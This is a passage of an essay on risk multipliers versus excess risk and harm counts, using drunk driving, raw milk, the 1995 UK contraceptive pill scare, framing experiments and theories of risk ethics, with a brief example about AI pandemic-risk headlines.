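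Dunn and Tefft's working paper estimates that the multiplier rose by about 30% between 1983–1987 and 2008–2012, to roughly 11 if one applies the paper's correction for differences between states. Over the same years, the cost that drunk drivers imposed on others fell. Cars and roads became safer for everyone, but sober drivers benefited more, so the multiplier rose while deaths fell. Anyone who tracked only the multiplier would have thought the problem was getting worse. Using data up to 2017, Tefft and Dunn (2020) found in *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States* that both trends had sharply reversed in the last five years of the data.

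### One trip and the national total

Levitt told HealthDay (2001) that a drunk driver has about one chance in 5 million of a fatal crash for each mile driven. Dividing by 13 gives one in 65 million for a sober driver. For a ten-mile trip home, the figures are:

- drunk: 1 in 500,000
- sober: 1 in 6.5 million
- excess risk: about 1 in 540,000

Someone who drove home drunk every night for 50 years would have a 3.6% chance of a fatal crash at these rates. One drunk trip adds about a fifth as much risk as doing Activity A once.

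The chance of killing somebody else is even smaller. Valuing a life at $3 million, Levitt and Porter estimate that drunk drivers cost other people at least 30 cents a mile. At 30 cents, that is one death per 10 million miles, or a one-in-a-million chance on a ten-mile trip home.

These tiny risks add up to a large total because so many people take them. *New study by economist Levitt determines risks of fatal crashes* (Harms, 2002) reports that the same research put the national cost of drinking and driving at $9 billion or more a year. At $3 million a life, that is about 3,000 deaths.

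Official counts are much higher. In 2012, 10,322 Americans died in crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers, 31% of all road deaths. But some of those crashes would have happened anyway, and many of the dead were the drunk drivers themselves. Dunn and Tefft estimated that 2,784 fewer other people would have died if every drunk driver had been sober. The harm count for drunk driving can therefore differ by a factor of almost four, depending on whose deaths it includes and whether it counts deaths that would have happened anyway.

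### Is one drunk trip a serious offence?

The philosopher Douglas Husak raised this question in *Is Drunk Driving a Serious Offense?* (1994), and is known for doubting that it is. Levitt's later figures make the case for doubt more precise. When an offence has hurt nobody, its seriousness should depend on how bad the harm could have been and how likely it was. Death is the worst harm, but the chance of killing someone else on a ten-mile drunk trip is about one in a million. Sober trips that are just as dangerous are legal. Levitt pointed out that a drunk driver who goes five miles exposes others to as much risk as a sober driver who goes 65. By that reckoning, driving ten miles drunk is no worse than driving 130 miles sober to see a friend, which nobody thinks is wrong.

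This argument is about how severely to punish drunk driving. A person could accept all of it and still want a small fine.

Drunk drivers together kill thousands of people though each takes only a tiny risk, but this does not distinguish them from sober drivers. About 23,000 people died on American roads in 2012 in crashes without an alcohol-impaired driver, and each of those drivers had also taken a tiny risk. Yet *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that people widely regard driving as a clear example of a risk that drivers may impose on others, even though crashes are the leading cause of death among children, teenagers and young adults.

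A better reply is to compare what each driver gets for the same risk, which is 130 miles of travel for the sober driver and ten for the drunk driver. If a sober person had driven those ten miles instead, the danger would have been 12/13, or 92%, lower. The multiplier is useful here because it compares two ways of getting the same benefit, and so shows how much of the risk was avoidable.

Even so, avoiding the risk might cost more than it is worth. At 30 cents a mile, the trip home imposes an expected cost of $3 on other people, which is less than most taxi fares. If a life is valued at $9.1 million, as the US Department of Transportation valued it in 2012, the expected cost is about $9. These figures leave out injuries, property damage and families' grief, so the real cost is higher, but not obviously more than the price of a taxi and a second trip to collect the car.

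Levitt and Porter's recommendation follows the same logic. They calculated that a penalty equivalent to $8,000 per arrest would make drunk drivers pay for the harm they cause, given how rarely the police catch them (the figures imply about one arrest per 27,000 miles driven drunk). But a penalty set this way is a price, and the reasoning behind it gives no grounds to object to a driver who willingly pays and keeps driving drunk. Most people want drunk driving to stop, but expected cost alone does not justify that. They need a further reason, such as that other road users never agreed to the danger and gain nothing from it.

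Others reply that absolute risk should not decide the question. Steinbock (1985), in *Drunk Driving*, argued that a significant class of drunk drivers who kill someone are guilty of murder, even without intending to kill. That explains why a fatal crash is serious, but it does little to explain what is wrong with the other 499,999 trips. *Yes Douglas Husak, Drunk Driving is a Serious Offense* (2020) holds that anyone over the limit deserves punishment, whether or not they hurt somebody or seemed impaired. But without an account of why the act is wrong when the risk is so low, this claim mostly restates the disagreement.

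The case for doubt is strongest for drivers barely over the limit. The opinion column *Are drunk driving laws too harsh* (Observer Today, 2016) says that about seven in ten drunk-driving crashes involve a driver at 0.15% or more, nearly twice today's usual limit of 0.08%. It adds that a light woman can exceed 0.08% with two beers in an hour. A multiplier of 13 is an average over everyone above the limit, so it probably overstates the danger of the two-beer driver and understates that of the driver at 0.15%. A law with a single threshold treats both as the same offence.

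### Motorcycles, horses and ecstasy

Suppose a motorcyclist were exactly 13 times as likely per mile to have a fatal crash as a sober car driver. The multiplier and the excess risk would then match a drunk driver's. If either figure alone determined whether an activity should be banned, the law would have to ban both activities or neither. Few people would accept that, because the motorcyclist has chosen a danger that falls mostly on himself.

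Drunk drivers, like motorcyclists, kill themselves more often than they kill others. In Dunn and Tefft's 2004–2011 data on night-time collisions between a drunk and a sober driver in which one of the two died, the drunk driver died about two and a half times as often as the sober one. Drunk driving differs from motorcycling in that it also kills a large number of other people.

A ban on motorcycling would also take more away from people than a ban on drunk driving does. A drunk driver can make the same journey sober and lose very little, but someone who loves motorcycling cannot get the same thing from a car, even though it is safer.

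Drug laws fit this pattern badly. The British psychiatrist David Nutt caused a political row in 2009 by comparing the harms of ecstasy with those of horse riding. Both mostly endanger people who choose to take part, and both give pleasure that is hard to get in other ways, yet Britain bans only ecstasy. Nutt's comparison could support legalising ecstasy, or it could suggest that lawmakers have reasons for the ban other than physical risk, such as addiction, disorder or disapproval of intoxication.

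### Raw milk: a huge multiplier and few victims

Raw milk has a far larger multiplier than drunk driving. *Outbreak-Related Disease Burden Associated with Consumption of Unpasteurized Cow’s Milk and Cheese* (Costard, Espejo et al., 2017) estimated illnesses from four kinds of bacteria using American outbreak records from 2009 to 2014. Unpasteurised milk and cheese caused about 92 illnesses per billion servings, compared with 0.11 for pasteurised products, a ratio of about 840. Only 3.2% of Americans drank unpasteurised milk and 1.6% ate unpasteurised cheese, but these products accounted for 96% of the illnesses.

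Even so, the total was small. Costard and colleagues estimated that pasteurising all milk and cheese would prevent 732 illnesses and 21 hospital admissions a year. They counted only outbreak illnesses, so isolated cases would add to this. The excess risk is about one illness in 11 million servings, and most people who fall ill do not need hospital care.

The ratio is also easily changed because the baseline is close to zero. It falls to 45 for hospital admissions, and for *Listeria*, the rarest of the four infections but a dangerous one, pasteurised products did slightly worse. Using a longer set of records, Koski, Kisselburgh and colleagues (2022), in *Foodborne illness outbreaks linked to unpasteurised milk*, found 2,645 reported illnesses linked to raw milk between 1998 and 2018 and 2,133 linked to pasteurised milk, with three deaths from each. Surveys suggest that 1–2% of adults drink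 raw milk in a given week and about 70% drink pasteurised milk. By this crude comparison, raw milk caused between 44 and 87 times as many illnesses per drinker. The pasteurised total includes one large outbreak in California, and the comparison shows how much one bad outbreak can change a multiplier when the baseline is tiny.

American laws on raw milk restrict its sale but do not punish anyone for drinking it. Since 1987 the FDA has prohibited shipping raw milk across state lines for sale to consumers. As of May 2019, 23 states and the District of Columbia prohibited all sales within their borders, while 27 states allowed them, 13 of these only on the farm.

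| Activity | Compared with | Risk multiplier | Excess risk per act | Yearly harm count | US legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving while legally drunk | The same trip sober | 13 | 1 fatal crash in 540,000 ten-mile trips | 2,784 extra deaths of others (2012) | Crime |
| Driving sober | Not travelling | No useful figure | 1 fatal crash in 6.5 million ten-mile trips | About 23,000 deaths (2012) | Legal with a licence |
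| Eating or drinking raw dairy products | Pasteurised products | About 840 | 1 illness in 11 million servings | 732 extra illnesses | Legal to drink raw milk; many states ban its sale |

### Which factor fits the law best?

The risk multiplier is a poor guide to which activities are crimes. Raw milk's multiplier is about 65 times that of drunk driving, yet drinking raw milk is not a crime. The harm count is no better a guide, since sober driving has by far the highest count in the table and is legal.

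Who bears the risk better explains why drunk driving is a crime and motorcycling is legal, and perhaps why states don't penalize people for drinking raw milk. It might also explain why many states still restrict raw-milk sales. People under 20 made up 48% of those who fell ill in outbreaks between 2013 and 2018, and parents presumably chose the milk for many of them. But danger to others cannot be enough to justify a ban, because sober driving also endangers others and is legal.

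The missing factor seems to be what people would lose under a ban. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimate that drivers in the states that did so went only about 2.5 miles per hour faster and that the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. The states accepted the additional deaths in return for shorter journeys, even though some of the victims had surely not wanted to go faster.

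A cheap, safer substitute reduces that loss. A taxi does this for a drunk driver, and pasteurised milk does it for most milk drinkers. de Klerk and Robinson (2022), in *Drivers and hazards of consumption of unpasteurised bovine milk and milk products*, report that people seek out raw milk for its taste and supposed health benefits. They add that science does not support all of the health claims, though some studies have linked raw milk to effects on asthma and allergies.

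A combination of factors therefore fits best. Lawmakers tend to ban an activity when it imposes an avoidable risk on other people and participants would lose little from a ban. The risk multiplier shows how much of the risk a substitute would remove, and the harm count shows whether the problem is big enough to justify police time. Ecstasy remains an exception. A few familiar cases can't prove that lawmakers follow this rule, and an existing law isn't necessarily right.

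### What a ban does to its own harm count

When a banned activity hurts few people, the ban may be working, or few people would do the activity anyway. The low count therefore doesn't show that the ban is unnecessary, though people sometimes argue that it does. A ban affects the count by changing the number of people exposed, which is one of the terms in the formula for excess cases. The ban's benefit is the difference between the count with the ban and the count without it, which nobody can observe directly.

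Dunn and Tefft estimate that 10.8% of night-time drivers were legally drunk in 1983–1987 and 5.5% in 2008–2012. If the share returned to 10.8% and nothing else changed, the 2,784 extra deaths from drunk driving in 2012 would roughly double to about 5,500. Dunn and Tefft think the decline suggests that enforcement, changing attitudes or both have worked, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

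Other evidence on the effect of the law is mixed. *The law and drunk driving*, a review of research, reports that drunk driving often fell after countries set blood-alcohol limits or ran enforcement campaigns, but then tended to rise gradually again. It found little support for the claim that harsher punishments deter people. In Stockton, California, dedicated police patrols cut drunk-driving crashes by 10–15%, according to NSF's *Drunken Driving Costs and Risk Measured More Accurately by Economists* (2001). So how many deaths the law prevents probably depends more on whether drivers expect to be caught than on the terms of the statute.

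A ban can also distort the multiplier. Levitt and Porter found that where first offenders faced tougher punishments, the remaining drinking drivers were more dangerous on average. They attributed this to less drunk people giving up driving while the drunkest continued. The law may therefore have raised the multiplier while reducing deaths, and a campaigner who cited the high multiplier would be describing the drivers the law had failed to deter.

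Researchers can compare places that ban raw milk sales with places that allow them. Koski and colleagues found that states allowing sales had 3.2 times as many outbreaks as those prohibiting them, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.6. Among states that allowed sales, those permitting them in shops had 3.6 times as many outbreaks as those permitting them only on farms. These differences are consistent with bans reducing illness, but the model as they describe it does not adjust for population or for how much raw milk people drank before the laws changed. The differences could also arise if states with many raw-milk drinkers are more likely to legalise sales.

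Whitehead and Lake (2018) calculate in *Recent Trends in Unpasteurized Fluid Milk Outbreaks, Legalization, and Consumption* that the outbreak rate fell by 74% between 2005 and 2016, after adjusting for growth in population and consumption, even as legal sales spread. This finding and the previous one seem to conflict but are compatible, because better hygiene on farms could make each glass safer while legalisation increases the number of glasses people drink.

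The 24 jurisdictions that prohibited raw milk sales had 16 single-state outbreaks between them in six years. A legislator deciding whether to keep such a ban cannot tell from that count how many illnesses ending it would cause, because that depends on how many more servings people would drink. At Costard and colleagues' rate, each additional 100 million servings would cause about nine illnesses, which the freedom to buy raw milk might justify.

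## Does the way a risk is stated change what people want banned?

Studies of medical treatments have repeatedly shown that people find a change in risk more impressive when it is stated as a ratio than as a difference. There is little direct evidence on whether a ratio also makes people want to ban a hazard. The best-known real case, a British warning about contraceptive pills, seems to have caused a great deal of harm, but it cannot show how much of the alarm came from the ratio.

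### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995 the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein, a condition that is occasionally fatal. The committee sent 190,000 letters to family doctors, pharmacists and public-health directors, and the media reported the warning. The Independent reported that officials advised about 1.5 million women to change brands.

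Two psychologists, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, give the risks behind the warning:

| Group | Clots per 20,000 women | Risk compared with not taking the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | 2 | 1 |
| Taking an older, second-generation pill | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Taking a third-generation pill | 6 | 3 times |
| Pregnant | 12 | 6 times |

The risk did double, from about 1 in 7,000 to about 2 in 7,000. But the multiplier depends on what the newer pills are compared with. They tripled the risk for a woman who would otherwise take no pill, and halved it for one who would otherwise be pregnant.

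The advice was better than its reputation. If these are yearly risks, moving 1.5 million women from newer pills to older ones would prevent 225 clots a year, and the women would still have a contraceptive. The multiplier compared two ways of getting much the same benefit, like driving drunk and taking a taxi. Problems arose when women stopped taking the pill instead of switching. Their doctors were often unprepared. In *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, Mansour and Szarewski (1999) note that the committee issued its warning before the underlying studies were published, and that many doctors received the letter only after the media had reported the story.

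Researchers have also disputed whether the newer pills were more dangerous. Some argue that they were not, citing *Effect of 1995 pill scare on rates of venous thromboembolism* (Farmer, Williams and colleagues, 2000), which compared clot rates before and after the warning. But *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, reports that research since 1995 has found a higher risk with third-generation pills.

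### How many abortions did the warning cause?

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer report 13,600 additional abortions in the following year, an increase of almost 9% after a period of decline, along with 26,000 additional conceptions. They put the cost to the National Health Service at about £46 million. Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances* gives 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales, about as many extra births, and about 800 more conceptions among girls under 16.

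The increase is well documented. According to The Independent, the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 the following June. It is less certain how much of this rise the warning caused, because the usual figure attributes all of it to the warning and there was no comparison group. Rebecca Wood, who wrote a study of the episode for the national statistics office, thought that one pill user in 20 may have stopped taking it, but said only that it was "very likely that the Pill scare had some effect".

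Other estimates varied widely. *Pill panic led to 3,000 abortions* (Dobson, April 1996) reported a national figure from doctors in Bristol who had seen 52 cases. *Pill scare drives abortions to record* (Jury, 1999) reported that the rate was still climbing in 1998. Women may have lost confidence in the pill for years, or something else may also have been pushing the rate up. The estimate of 13,000 could be too high or too low, since abortions might have kept falling without the warning.

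The main harm from the warning was the unwanted pregnancies. At the rates in the table, 26,000 extra pregnancies would cause about 16 clots, roughly 8 more than if the same women had stayed on the newer pills. If even a tenth of the 1.5 million women switched to older pills, they would avoid about 22 clots. People who tell this story often add that pregnancy causes more clots than the pill does, but the figures do not support the conclusion that the warning failed to prevent clots.

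The episode also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. The warning came as an emergency announcement about a potentially fatal condition, and there was no comparison group of doctors whose letter said "3 more clots per 20,000 women" instead. In France, a single patient's case set off a similar uproar in 2012, when a young woman who had suffered a stroke while taking a third-generation pill sued the manufacturer and the drug regulator. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer think that many of the British pregnancies might have been avoided if women had known the absolute numbers, which is plausible but would have to be tested in an experiment.

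### Experiments on how a risk is stated

The largest body of evidence comes from *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues that covers 35 studies. Its example is a drug that cuts the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. One can say that the drug halves the risk, lowers it by 5 percentage points, or prevents one fracture for every 20 people who take it.

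Participants found treatments more persuasive when they read the relative reduction in risk than when they read the absolute reduction, by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the relative reduction was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute reduction. The relative reduction also made the benefit seem larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, although that estimate is much less precise (0.03 to 0.79). It made almost no difference to how well people understood the effect. Health professionals reacted much as patients did.

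*Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997) found a related problem in how people value public programmes. People would pay less for government medical insurance against a disease if more of its victims were incurable, even when the number who could be cured stayed the same. In a second experiment, Baron described a reduction in risk either as a percentage or as a number of lives saved. The description did not change what people would pay, though they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others. This was also a mistake, because a given percentage reduction saves more people when the disease is common. Baron attributes these errors to people confusing proportions with differences, and he thinks the news media do the same.

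### Saving a larger share of a smaller group

Saving a given share of the people in danger is a relative risk reduction, while the number saved is a harm count in reverse. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested which of the two people respond to. They asked 162 students whether to send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went. That would meet 45% of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 refugees but only 2% in a camp of 250,000. The students chose to send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. (The researchers had left out students who believed that the plane would save more lives in a small camp.)

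Another 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher number when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. When the same students later saw the treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them by that number and 16% by the proportion saved.

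Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, got mixed results when they repeated two of the three experiments with 4,799 online participants in Britain and the United States. They twice reproduced the preference for small camps in the water-plane experiment. In the original, camp size accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors in the design, compared with 62% and 24% in the replications. But they failed three times to reproduce an earlier experiment, in which 54 students had compared programmes saving 4,500 refugees with unrelated road and employment projects. The new participants tended to favour the larger camp. The preference therefore depends on how the experimenter sets up the comparison, and can even reverse.

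In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested four explanations for why people will spend more to rescue a known victim, such as a child trapped in a well, than to prevent an equal number of anonymous deaths. Only one explanation, the share of the group that could be saved, was supported in both of their studies; how vividly a story described the victim was among those that were not. In one study, 86 people rated two road-safety programmes that would each save 25 lives a year. One would prevent all 25 deaths at a single interchange, and the other would prevent 25 of the country's 50,000 road deaths. About half gave the interchange a higher priority, and 15% favoured the national programme. A second study, with 121 airport visitors, found a weaker effect in the same direction that just missed statistical significance.

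### Would people ban more?

None of these experiments tested whether a ratio makes people more likely to support a ban. The Cochrane review covers treatments that reduce a risk, not activities that raise one, and it found no studies that involved policy makers or measured behaviour. The other experiments mostly asked people how to spend money. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer cite evidence that health authorities rated rehabilitation and screening programmes more favourably when they read relative risk reductions, but these officials were also deciding what to fund.

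Jenni and Loewenstein came closest to asking about a ban. They told people that about 100 young American children a year suffocated on thin plastic, and asked how high a priority they would give to a law phasing it out of toy packaging and dry cleaning. No version stated the risk as a ratio. The versions differed only in how much the toll varied from year to year, from 92 to 110 deaths or from 34 to 168, and support did not differ significantly between them.

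People who are alarmed by an activity's risk may not want it banned. Supporting a treatment or a rescue requires little sacrifice from the person answering the question, while a ban may take away something he or she enjoys. Many people know that motorcycling is dangerous and would still vote to keep it legal. Researchers could test the effect of wording directly and cheaply. They could tell a third of their participants that Activity A makes a fatal accident ten times as likely, tell another third that it adds 9 deaths per million people a year, and give the rest both figures, then ask everyone whether to ban the activity, license it or leave it alone.

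### Is the effect an error or a value?

Slovic, one of the researchers behind the refugee experiments, thinks it is an error. In *Valuing life* (2024) he says the way people value lives shows "profound incoherence", because a life that people would protect vigorously on its own loses value when many others are in danger. There is good evidence for his view. In the experiment with 54 students, 22 said that saving 4,500 people was equally good in either camp, yet they had earlier tended to rate it higher in the small one (though with so few people this could be chance). The preference also weakens when people see the options side by side and reverses in some replications, so it does not look like a considered principle. The size of the group also depends partly on how the risk is described. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population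 kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody.

The best argument that the effect expresses a value is that many people stand by it. When Jenni and Loewenstein showed 41 people both road programmes and let them answer "equally important", 21 still chose the interchange and only 3 chose the national programme. People may think it unfair for a few to bear most of a risk, or think that deaths concentrated in one family or town harm the survivors more. American workplace law reflects a similar concern, since the Benzene test protects a small group of workers who face a high risk. However, the road experiment is a poor test of this idea, because knowing that all 25 deaths happen at one interchange does not tell people how many drivers use it or how much risk each driver faces.

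Even if concern for a concentrated group is a sound value, it does not support judging hazards by their multiplier. Activity A has the larger multiplier, but Activity B adds far more risk for each participant, so someone who worries about heavy risks to particular people should worry more about B.

Being swayed by a ratio is harder to defend as a reflection of people's values, because the drug in the hip-fracture example prevents the same number of fractures however a doctor describes it. But it is not always irrational. A woman who hears only that her pill doubles the risk of a clot has to guess the baseline, and she might reasonably assume that the government would not issue an emergency warning about a tiny risk. Telling her the baseline is easier than correcting a bias.

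### "Five times more likely"

Press reports on AI can leave readers with the same gap. One headline in July 2025 was that AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The underlying forecast was for man-made epidemics, and a reader who isn't told that could easily apply the multiplier to the wrong baseline. Suppose natural pandemics have a 2% chance of starting each year and man-made ones 0.1%. Making man-made pandemics five times as likely would raise the total from 2.1% to 2.5%, so pandemics overall would be only about 1.2 times as likely.

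Giving only the difference could mislead people in the opposite direction. In the same invented case, AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year, which sounds trivial. If a man-made pandemic killed a million people on average, that increase would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. For a rare catastrophe, readers need the baseline, the new probability, the size of the event and the period the probabilities cover.

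Experiments that vary only how a risk is stated and then ask about a ban are hard to find, and those on AI are even harder to find. Until someone runs them on AI, a poll in which people support an AI ban just after reading "five times more likely" is weak evidence of what they would want if they also knew the baseline risk.

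## Which measure do theories of risk ethics support?

Most theories of risk ethics support some form of excess risk as the measure, not the multiplier, but they disagree about whether to add it up across people. Expected-harm reasoning adds up the excess harm to everyone and subtracts it from the benefits. Under contractualism and most theories of rights, what matters is the excess risk to each person and what that person gets in return. The multiplier matters in its own right only in theories of culpability, which concern how much blame someone deserves for taking a risk.

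### Adding up expected harm

Expected-harm reasoning, the utilitarian approach to risk, multiplies each possible benefit and harm by its probability, adds the results, and favours the option with the best total. The option most likely to turn out well can therefore be the wrong one. *Small chance of disaster*, which defends the approach, notes that a slight risk of a great disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision.

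Suppose N people take part in an activity, each gains a benefit b, and the harm, when it happens, has a cost h. Then:

net expected value = N × [b − baseline risk × (multiplier − 1) × h]

In this approach, the multiplier matters only in combination with the baseline, as with the thresholds for Activities A and B. The harm count is only half of the calculation because it leaves out b. Because the approach also considers b, it can accept 23,000 road deaths a year from sober driving and still condemn an activity that kills fifty people for no benefit.

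Critics object that the approach ignores who gains and who loses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, it lets a large enough gain to one person justify any loss to another, and it makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering someone else for the same advantage. It would judge a motorcyclist and a drunk driver alike if they caused equal expected harm for equal benefit. *So severe and close restraint* describes the same complaint against cost-benefit analysis, which is how governments mostly apply this reasoning. The approach also implies that curing enough headaches is worth a death.

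Utilitarians reply that people already accept this last trade. Someone who drives to the chemist for aspirin takes a tiny chance of dying, and of killing a stranger, to get rid of a headache. If a billion people made the trip, some of them would die, yet hardly anyone thinks the trip is wrong. The reply works well when the people at risk also benefit, but it is much weaker when the benefit goes to others.

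### Justifying a risk to each person

Under contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if one could justify it to every person it affects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and that an act must be justifiable to the person with the strongest objection. A rescuer should therefore save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache, because none of them has an objection nearly as strong as hers.

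The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, describes a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The expected value for each child is then 8 with the first vaccine and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with the second.

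Frick is an "ex ante" contractualist, which means he compares people's prospects before the outcome is known. He chooses the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. An "ex post" contractualist compares the outcomes. About 1,000 children would die from the virus after getting the second vaccine, and each of them would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine. According to Rüger, Scanlon held the ex post view but has since changed his position and credited Frick.

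On Frick's view, a person's objection to an activity depends on three quantities:

strength of objection = own excess risk × severity of harm − own benefit

This resembles the Benzene test with the benefit added. It uses neither the multiplier nor the number of other people at risk. The ex post view does depend on that number, because it considers the chance that at least one person will die, which is 1 − (1 − excess risk)^N. With a one-in-a-million risk, that chance is 0.1% for a town of 1,000 people and practically 100% for a country of 100 million. The same vaccine could therefore be permissible in the town and forbidden in the country, though it is equally safe for each child in both. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine will turn out not to have been in the interests of the children who died.

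Drunk driving is a harder case for the ex ante view than it looks. Contractualists judge general permissions, not single trips, so the relevant risk is the one that all drunk drivers together impose on each person. Drunk driving caused 2,784 extra deaths of other people in 2012, a risk of roughly 9 in a million for each of about 314 million Americans. At the government's valuation of a life, avoiding that risk is worth about $80 a year to each person, and anyone who would drive drunk only now and then should gladly give up the permission in exchange for safer roads. But a man who wants to drive home drunk every Friday would need 52 taxis a year, which would cost far more than $80. On a strict comparison of individual burdens, he has the strongest objection of anyone to losing the permission, and contractualists can't easily say that his burden is smaller than the risk to any one pedestrian.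 They can say that his objection is unreasonable because he could drink less, or that the death toll would be higher without the law.

### Small risks to many and a large risk to one

The dispute over adding up small risks is sharpest when reducing them would mean letting someone die for certain. In another of Frick's cases, Jones is trapped in a mine and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would save Jones, since a person facing certain death has a stronger claim than a person facing a 2-point increase in risk. If there were 1,000 other miners, though, rescuing Jones would mean 20 more deaths among them on average. Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" in this case and brings in a separate concern for people's overall well-being to correct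 it. Rüger thinks this leaves contractualism with only a small role, because its defenders can call on some other principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Rüger also describes a case in which the ex ante view seems to give up what made contractualism attractive. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, and someone must choose which he shoots at. If he shoots at the one ordinary glass box, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, which are stronger, the boxes will stop the bullets but the hostages will be left slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists protect her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62, while shooting at the others gives 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52. On the ex ante view, Zeta should now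 be left to die to spare each of the others a minor injury, even though only what people know has changed.

Francis asks whether to save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. The second option saves 800 lives in expectation. Both the ex ante view and the usual ex post views favour the Texans, but Francis favours the New Yorkers. He starts from the idea that many serious harms, such as lost limbs, can outweigh one somewhat worse harm, such as a death, but no number of trivial harms like headaches can. He argues that a small risk of death belongs with the serious harms because each New Yorker stands to lose a life.

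His argument against the ex ante view is the more convincing part. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and the only alternative is to let one known Californian die. Each New Yorker's risk is again one in 10,000, so the ex ante view implies that we should save the Californian and let 800 people die. A theory with that implication must be missing something, which seems to be the expected number of deaths. If Francis is right, that number matters even to people who reject utilitarianism, as long as the harms on both sides are comparably serious.

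Other philosophers have tried to combine the two contractualist views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under. *Risks and Weak Aggregation* would use the ex ante view where people's interests do not conflict and the ex post view where they are known to conflict. That division fits the earlier cases fairly well, since a motorcyclist weighs his own risk against his own pleasure, while a drunk driver's interests conflict with those of his victims.

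### Rights against being put at risk

A theory of rights begins with what one person may do to another. Robert Nozick was the first to discuss risk in a moral theory of rights, according to a research summary from Stockholm University. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small the chance of violating someone's right must be before imposing that chance is no longer itself a violation. He also held that people who ban a risky activity must compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive. Judith Jarvis Thomson later doubted that people have a right against risk distinct from a right against harm. David McCarthy defended such a right and argued that those who infringe it can owe compensation for the risk alone.

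Read strictly, a right not to have risks imposed on you forbids any excess risk above zero, however small. It would extend the Delaney Clause's zero-risk rule from food additives to everything people do. Driving sober would violate the rights of every pedestrian on the route, and lighting a gas stove in a block of flats would violate the rights of the neighbours. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that an unqualified right would drastically restrict people's freedom, but he denies that a theory of rights can treat imposed risks as generally unobjectionable. The right therefore needs exceptions, and which measure matters depends on what they are.

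Compensation is one possible exception, because the payment has to cover the expected harm to each person, which makes that harm the relevant measure. But negligence law requires both fault and causation, as *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* sets out, so a careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing. A payment for every risk would also be absurdly small and would have to go to thousands of strangers. Even if an insurance fund solved that problem, a rich drunk driver could buy permission to put others at risk.

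Sven Ove Hansson's proposal in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* does not require payment. In his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Sober drivers endanger each other about equally, and all of them get to use the roads. A drunk driver benefits from everyone else's sobriety while imposing 13 times the risk that a sober driver imposes on him. This explains why a single drunk trip is wrong even if its risk is small, and it makes the multiplier a measure of how unequal the exchange is.

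"Advantage" is hard to define in Hansson's account. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from deliveries and ambulances, but she might prefer a town with no cars. If a system has to be better for her than every alternative, almost none will qualify, and we are back to the strict right. But if it only has to be better than having no system, a very dangerous one could qualify. Hansson can reply that the system also has to be equitable, which would rule out one that puts most of the risk on pedestrians. Then equity, more than advantage, would determine which systems are acceptable, and a regulator would still need to know how much inequality is too much.

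### Recklessness and the multiplier

The best case for the multiplier comes from theories of culpability. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that has shaped criminal law in many American states, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk and his conduct is a "gross deviation" from that of a law-abiding person. The excess risk measures how much danger he creates. The ratio between his risk and the risk of someone taking ordinary care measures how far he departs from the norm:

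departure from ordinary care = risk of the conduct ÷ risk of the same activity done with ordinary care

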